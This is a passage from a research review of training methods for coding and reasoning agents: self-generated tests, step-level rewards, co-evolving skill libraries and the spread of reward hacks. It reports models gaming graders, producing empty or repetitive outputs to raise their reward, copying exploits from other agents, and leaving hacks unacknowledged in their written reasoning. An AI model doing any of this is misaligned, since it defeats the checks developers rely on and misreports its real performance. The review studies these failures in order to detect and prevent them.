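Code-A1 also keeps artifacts for longer than *MONA* or CURE. Its Mistake Book stores tests that earlier programs for the same problem failed. The coder's reward averages its results on the stored and new tests, so it can't get full reward by passing a weak batch of new tests while it still fails stored ones. The test writer gets a higher reward when its new tests are harder for the program than the stored ones. The developers intend the store to stop old mistakes from returning, but the system deletes a test once the current programs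 pass it, so the store can no longer catch that mistake if a later program repeats it.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes, Code-A1 matched or exceeded models trained on human-written tests and did better than a single model trained in both roles. That single model wrote tests without seeing the code, a restriction meant to prevent reward hacking. The comparison therefore supports Code-A1's overall design, but doesn't show how much self-collusion would have occurred without the restriction.

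Nunez (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, returned to a single model with CoVer, a system whose reward is based on information. A test earns more when its results help more to identify which programs are correct. A test that every program passes, or that every program fails, carries no information. A test that only bad programs pass is informative but misleading, so a gate withholds the reward unless better programs are more likely to pass. On five benchmarks, CoVer raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by 5.8 points for a model with seven billion parameters and 7.1 points for one with 14 billion. The reward is meant to prevent a failure that Nunez calls "permissiveness collapse".

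*ATGen* (2025) makes the training data harder as the test writer improves. Another model searches for programs that pass the current tests but fail a trusted set of tests. The test writer then trains on these programs, which contain bugs that its current tests miss.

All four systems use something the models did not write to establish which programs or tests are right. CURE needs no reference programs, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that CURE still uses the dataset's tests to label programs as correct or incorrect. That outside check is probably the main protection against weak tests, because even a well-designed reward can't reveal an error that the code and the tests share.

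Even without reward hacking, an agent that misunderstands a task may write wrong code and then confirm it with tests based on the same misunderstanding. If those tests decide the reward, training reinforces the mistake. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) cites research in which tests written after the code caught 14% of its faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests.

### When the early output is a verdict or a task

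A model can also grade its own answers directly, without tests. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained this way began to approve too many of its own answers. Over 400 training steps, its score on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, fell by about 19 points, to well below where it had started. When the same weights produce both the answers and the grades, training can increase the reward by improving the answers or by making the grading more lenient. A lenient grade has the same effect as a weak test, since the model's own output makes the reward easier to earn, though the agent doesn't keep the grade as an artifact.

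Rewarding answers for passing trusted tests doesn't necessarily solve this. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model to write programs and to compare pairs of them, and rewards the programs only for passing trusted tests. It warns that if the model practices on pairs of wrong programs, it may start writing empty or obviously wrong ones. Presumably this is because such programs are easy to grade correctly. The model may also learn to give every program a middling score, which is never badly wrong. To prevent this, *$V_1$* rewards only scores that are close enough to the right answer.

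Self-play systems can fail earlier, when one part writes the tasks that another part trains on. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a proposer writes a short program and an input, and a solver predicts the output. These programs are artifacts in the broad sense because the solver works on them. The study varied the rewards and switched on or off a gate that controls what enters the training data by running the programs. Without the gate, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward tested. When the solver's reward did not depend on correct answers, giving the proposer access to them made the collapse faster. Checking what entered the training data was therefore more important than improving the proposer's reward.

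### Scores for separate reasoning steps

A developer can try to avoid delayed rewards by scoring each step as the agent takes it. In mathematics, a process reward model does this by estimating whether each step of a written solution is correct. These steps resemble skills, notes and tests because later steps build on earlier ones, but the agent writes them within one answer and doesn't keep them for another task.

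Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, showed that the way training combines these scores can decide whether it works. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores. Their alternative, PURE, uses the worst step. If step *w* has the lowest score, the credit for step *t* is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

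Suppose a solution begins with two sensible but general remarks and then makes an error at the fourth step:

| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| Describes an approach | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Sets up the equation | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Makes an error | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| States the result | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

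Before any comparison with other solutions, summing the step scores strongly reinforces the opening remarks, even though the solution is wrong. The sum also grows with every extra step that scores above zero. The worst-step method discourages everything that led to the error, and adding more good steps can't increase the credit. Summing the scores of every edit to a skill bank would create the same danger, because a writer could get more reward by making more edits. SkillOS avoids this by averaging its call reward.

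With summed scores, training collapsed after 25 steps. The model learned to write general thoughts about a problem without solving it. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%. With the worst-step method, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version scored 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers, and the model learned about three times as fast.

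Changing the sum did not remove every loophole. Cheng and colleagues found that another way of computing the average used for comparison penalized answers with more steps, so the model put its whole solution into one step. They fixed this by averaging over tokens instead of steps.

A third hack appeared even with the worst-step method. Around training step 270, the model began to give irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or no reply at all. The process reward model scores text from left to right, without access to what comes next, so it gave high scores to harmless openings even when nothing useful followed. This happened in every experiment that relied only on step scores. The 49.3% result comes from a version saved during training, so it doesn't show how the model performed after the hack set in.

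The most effective remedy was to check some final answers. When Cheng and colleagues supplied correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, training stayed stable and the average score rose to 53.3%. Most of that increase came from AMC23, a test of only 40 problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the three successful methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. But this approach also had the highest average with two other base models, so the benefit probably wasn't just luck on one test.

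In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues still checked some final answers but doubled the step scores, which gave them too much weight. At training step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still ended with the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried giving no reward for correct answers that their program flagged as repetitive, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program could not detect.

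## Training the skill library and the agent together

SkillOS and CODESKILL keep the executor frozen, so a skill that suits it early in training still suits it later. Other systems train the agent while rewriting its skill bank, so that each adapts to the other, which researchers call co-evolution. This lets the agent learn to use its skills better, but a skill's value then changes as the agent does.

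### The loop

*SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early system of this kind. Its agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first learns by imitating examples of OpenAI's o3 solving tasks using skills. It then trains with GRPO, with skills in its prompt and success at the task as its only reward. At intervals, the system tests the agent on separate validation tasks. For each type of task with a success rate below 40%, o3 reads a sample of the failures and writes skills to prevent them. Training continues with the larger skill library, the agent begins to fail in different ways, and the cycle repeats.

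The trained agent completed 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for an agent trained with GRPO and no skills. Some of that gap may come from o3's examples rather than the skills.

Many co-evolving systems also filter changes, keeping only those that help the current agent. Zhang and colleagues' system, for instance, keeps a skill only if its measured marginal utility is positive. The update rule that Xia and colleagues give for SkillRL adds new skills to the bank without this filter.

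### Testing new skills during training

*RESKILL* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without such a test. Its system keeps at most eight skills, each with a trigger that determines when it enters the agent's prompt. Every five training steps, Claude 4.5 Sonnet compares recent successes and failures and proposes a new version of the skill set, which can add, change and delete several skills at once.

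For the next five steps, the agent trains with both versions of the bank. GRPO already requires several attempts at each task, so ReSkill gives some attempts the old bank and the others the new one, and the test needs no extra runs. The comparison is fair because the attempts in a group share the same task and model weights. Skill-α's rollback reward uses a similar comparison to train the writer, whereas ReSkill uses it only to choose between banks.

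ReSkill divides the attempts by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. It begins by treating every possible success rate as equally likely for both versions. If a version then succeeds in *m* of *n* attempts, its estimated success rate is

$$\frac{m+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose the agent succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts with the new bank and in 11 of 20 with the old one. The estimated success rates are 68% and 55%, and the probability that the new bank is better is about 83%. Each attempt in the next step therefore uses the new bank with that probability. ReSkill also gives less weight to older results, because the agent has changed since then. At the end of the five steps, it keeps the bank with the higher estimate.

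This rule requires no minimum margin, so a new version that makes no difference has about an even chance of replacing the old one. The test therefore mainly protects the agent from clearly harmful changes.

He and colleagues compared the full system with simpler versions, using Qwen3-4B as the agent:

| Version | ALFWorld | Questions that require searching |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReSkill | 89.8% | 47.6% |
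| Both banks always get equal shares of the attempts | 73.2% | 46.0% |
| Every proposal accepted without a test | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| GRPO without skills | 75.3% | 44.6% |

When the system accepted every proposal, success on ALFWorld rose at first, then collapsed midway through training and never recovered. The agent finished 12.6 points below one that never had skills. Accepting every proposal did much less damage on the search questions, where the agent finished slightly ahead of plain GRPO.

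The version with equal shares also tested every proposal, yet it too finished below plain GRPO on ALFWorld. He and colleagues say this happened because bad proposals used up half of the training attempts. Mixing banks within a group may also hurt training. GRPO compares attempts that used different banks, so a sensible action can get a negative advantage just because its attempt had the worse bank.

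The quality of the writer mattered less. When the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote the skills instead of Claude, the system still reached 85.0% on ALFWorld.

Luck may account for part of these gaps. Many of the reported spreads over three replicates are exactly zero, which suggests that the replicates were repeated tests of one trained agent rather than three training runs. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, ran ReSkill themselves and saw a collapse even with the test in place. Their agent's success rate on ALFWorld without skills fell from 58.8% to 28.6% over 60 training steps, although it later recovered. A single collapse is therefore weak evidence that untested skills caused it. Still, accepting proposals without testing them exposes the agent to any bad one.

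### Why a well-matched pair can be fragile

Feng and colleagues examined what happens when someone edits the skill bank after training without retraining the agent. They argue that keeping only skills that help the current agent fits the agent and the bank to each other, so later edits tend to do harm.

Their argument makes two assumptions. One is that, in each round, the system picks the bank with which the current agent succeeds most often, out of the candidates available. The other is that the candidates in the final round include every rewording of the final bank that the argument covers. Let *J*(*θ*, *S*) be the success rate of agent *θ* with bank *S*, and let *θ*\* and *S*\* be the final agent and bank. Then, for every such rewording *S′*,

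$$J(\theta^*, S') \le J(\theta^*, S^*)$$

The system chose the best candidate for this agent, and the rewordings were all candidates, so none of them can be better for it. A rewording might well help an agent that played no part in the selection, because the same limit doesn't apply to that agent.

Feng and colleagues present both assumptions as idealizations, and real systems meet neither exactly. ReSkill compares one new bank with one old one and doesn't check every possible rewording. SkillRL's published update rule has no selection step, although Feng and colleagues classify it as rejecting skills that lower the reward. The proof also shows only the direction of the change, so a rewording could lower success by a tiny amount or by 20 points.

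Another part of the argument holds without these assumptions. Training rewards the agent only for succeeding with the current skill bank, so an agent that follows a skill's meaning can earn the same reward as one that depends on its exact wording. The two may then respond very differently when the skill is edited.

During ReSkill's training on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, the agent became more dependent on the exact wording of its skill bank. After 180 steps, it succeeded on 49.0% of tasks with the final bank and 47.0% with a reworded copy. After 300 steps, it succeeded on 50.3% with the final bank but only 40.1% with the reworded copy. A developer who measured success only with the original wording would choose the later agent, which did about one point better with that wording but about seven points worse with the reworded copy.

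### Editing the skills after training

To measure the problem, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o alter the final skill banks of four co-evolving systems in three ways. Reworded skills kept their original meaning. Incomplete skills lacked a necessary step or included irrelevant material. For example, advice to heat an object before placing it became advice just to place it. Misleading skills gave a wrong strategy, such as not cooling an object that needs it.

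The system chose skills using the original bank before the researchers swapped in the altered text. The agent therefore received the same selection of skills each time, so any change in its success came from the altered text.

The table shows success rates in the six settings tested. Evolving-RL is another co-evolving system, Mind2Web tests web browsing, and AMC23 consists of competition mathematics problems. The last column compares the worst of the three altered banks with the original, as a share of the original's improvement over using no skills.

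| Setting | Original bank | Reworded | Incomplete | Misleading | No skills | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 71% |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4% | 51.5% | 47.4% | 51.7% | 45.9% | 77% |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3% | 39.4% | 47.7% | 47.7% | 34.2% | 68% |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9% | 64.3% | 66.6% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2% | 23.2% | 20.3% | 20.4% | 15.8% | 52% |
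| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 81.5% | 80.9% | 75.3% | 54% |

In the worst case, success fell by 5 to 13 points, which removed 52% to 93% of the bank's benefit. Rewording alone lowered ReSkill's success by 10.9 points on ScienceWorld and 12.6 on ALFWorld.

A rewording can turn some failures into successes and some successes into failures, so averages understate the disruption. Rewording changed the result on 13% to 23% of tasks, compared with 6% to 8% when the researchers ran the agent twice with the original bank.

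Rewording did more harm than wrong advice in four of the six settings, but the difference was more than about one point only for ReSkill on ScienceWorld. Feng and colleagues conclude that the agents had learned the phrasing of their skills rather than the meaning. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven. The ALFWorld tests used the milder of two sets of misleading skills. In SkillRL's bank, rewording also changed more of the text, including the descriptions of when to use a skill and the notes on past mistakes, which the misleading version left unchanged.

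A paraphrase can also remove something useful without changing the meaning for a human reader. In one published example, "take" became "grab", but ALFWorld's command is "take". An agent that relied on the original word was not necessarily ignoring the skill's meaning.

Another limit is that each setting comes from one training run. The ReSkill agent in this study reached 76.9% on ALFWorld, well below the 89.8% that He and colleagues report, so the published agent might be more or less sensitive to edits. None of the six settings includes an agent trained with a fixed skill bank. Such an agent might also come to depend on the wording of its skills, in which case the selection of skills would not be the main cause of that dependence.

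### A high score that depends on the wording

The altered banks still beat having no skills in all six settings. For ReSkill on ALFWorld, the margin was only one point, which is too small to mean much with 140 test tasks. When the skills in that bank were changed, instead of their text, the agent's success rate was 59.4%, below the 62.0% it achieved without skills in the same tests. As in SAGE's test without skills, the agent had trained with skills, so these comparisons don't show how well it would do if it had trained without them.

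Feng and colleagues also tested earlier saved versions of each agent with the same final bank and altered copies of it. In five of the six settings, the drop in performance from at least one kind of edit grew significantly during training. Some of this growth is expected, because changing the skills does little harm to an agent that gains nothing from them. At the start of training, SkillRL's agent completed 5.2% of ALFWorld tasks with the bank and 21.7% without it.

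Gains in success with the original bank did not fully carry over to altered banks, most clearly for Evolving-RL. Between its first and last saved versions, success with the original bank rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, while success with incomplete skills went from 21.1% to 20.3%. In most other cases, success with the altered banks rose too, though usually by less.

All of this can happen without the agent exploiting anything. The agent completes the household tasks, and the simulator checks them properly. The high score is accurate for the agent and bank that produced it, and a developer can keep that score by changing neither. The score is misleading only when someone uses it to predict performance with a bank that people will keep editing.

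Feng and colleagues suggest training the agent with many versions of its skills, including reworded ones, so that success depends less on any single version, but they have not tested this. ReSkill exposes the agent to two versions at a time, and its agents still had the largest losses in the study, so two versions are evidently not enough.

He and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in a different test. They froze an agent that had trained on ALFWorld and let ReSkill write and test new skills for ScienceWorld. The agent improved quickly, while agents from competing methods stayed near zero. ReSkill still chose each new skill bank by how well it worked for that agent. The two results are compatible if a co-evolved agent can use new skills that have passed a test with it but does worse with untested edits. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by rerunning the agent before accepting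 an edit, even one that only improves the wording.

### How a skill bank can preserve a hack

Co-evolution can also carry a reward hack into later runs. Suppose a coding agent finds a flaw in its grading program that lets wrong solutions pass. The system records the run as a success, and the writer turns the trick into a skill. If honest attempts pass 30% of the time and the trick passes 95% of the time, the skill's measured marginal utility is 0.65, which few honest skills could match.

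ReSkill's test would accept this skill, and SAGE's bonus would reward its reuse. More test runs would only make the skill look more reliable, because every run uses the same faulty grader. Later agents could then retrieve the trick without discovering it themselves, and training would reinforce its use. The trick would remain in the bank even if the agent were replaced.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hacks can pass between agents in this way. The agents shared code, plans and a record of past work, rather than a trained skill bank.

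The researchers first produced two agents that cheat. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B on synthetic documents about the grading software and its weaknesses, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with GRPO on hard programming problems. The reward grader had the weaknesses described in the documents, and both models learned to exploit them. The exploits came from MacDiarmid and colleagues' 2025 study of reward hacking in production training.

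Hu and colleagues counted a solution as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak grader and failed a stricter one. They read 400 of the solutions that met all three conditions and confirmed that all were hacks.

In one experiment, other models received up to ten solutions by a cheating agent, from different problems, and were told that these were the team's earlier work and had passed the tests. In another, the cheating agent and a second agent separately solved the same series of 12 problems. After each problem, the system added both solutions and their grades to a shared memory, which the second agent could consult. The table shows how often the second agent's solutions were hacks when the cheating agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

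| Model that saw the cheating agent's work | Given ten solutions | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rates for the seven other models were below 4% in both experiments. A low rate doesn't always mean a model refused to cheat, since a weak model may fail to recognize the exploit or copy it correctly. The Gemma agent's exploit spread less, and with ten solutions, no model adopted it more than 19.1% of the time.

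The shared memory is closer to a skill bank, so its lower rates are probably the better guide. They were likely lower partly because the memory also held the second agent's own work.

Measuring only first attempts can understate how often a model hacks. GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt. But when that attempt failed and the researchers kept returning the error messages, it eventually produced a hack on 24.9% of those problems.

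Hacks also spread through written advice, the form most skills take. When other models carried out plans written by the cheating Qwen agent, 0.2% to 16.0% of single attempts were hacks, depending on the model. No attempts were hacks when the plans came from an agent that had not learned to cheat.

### When a hack spreads and when it dies out

Hu and colleagues then removed the cheating agent. They built chains in which each agent saw only passing solutions from the agent before it. Whether the hack grew or faded depended partly on how often the agents could pass honestly. If hacks are still rare, the share of hacks among passing solutions changes at each link by a factor of about

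$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

Here *k* is the number of solutions an agent sees, *θ*₁ is the chance that it produces a successful hack after seeing exactly one hack, and *u*₀ is its chance of passing when it sees no hacks. Suppose an agent sees five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a single hack. If it passes 80% of problems honestly, the factor is about 0.6 and the hack fades. At 30%, the factor is about 1.7 and the hack spreads, because fewer honest solutions dilute it.

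The experiments fit this pattern. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On problems that each model usually failed, hacks persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the Gemma agent's exploit became more common. Code comments justifying the exploit also became more frequent and more persuasive. Qwen3-235B's hacking rate was 61.3% when the shared memory came from the sixth agent in that chain, compared with 19.7% when it came from the original Gemma agent.

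A skill bank could have the same weakness on hard tasks, where a system has few honest successes to learn from. Rewriting a trick as clear general advice might also make it more convincing, as the added comments did. Hu and colleagues did not test either possibility with skills. A bank that often rewrites or deletes entries could just as easily lose the trick.

### Instructions and reviews

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models with prompts that described the exploits. The instructions ranged from asking for hacks to forbidding them. Forbidding hacks delayed the hacking and modestly reduced it, but all four models still learned to hack.

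The instructions also affected how openly some models described their hacks. Both Qwen models acknowledged about 98% of their hacks in their written reasoning when the prompt asked for hacks, but almost none when it forbade them. The prohibition can't fully explain this, because Qwen2.5-Coder-14B also left nearly all of its hacks unacknowledged under neutral instructions, and Gemma-3-12B usually acknowledged its hacks even when the prompt forbade them. A writer that builds skills from such records could therefore save a hack without any sign in the reasoning that something was wrong.

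Reviewing the code worked better. Asking a model whether its solution really solved the problem reduced hacking for every model tested, though most still produced some hacks. Separate reviewer models blocked most hacks but also rejected some correct solutions. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the weak grader. A developer who uses a judge to screen new skills might therefore do better not to show it whether the run behind each skill was labeled a success.

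The more direct protection is to check new skills with a grader that doesn't share the training grader's flaws. If a developer discovers a flaw later, a record of each skill's source tasks, like the one CODESKILL keeps, would let them find every skill that came from a hacked run.
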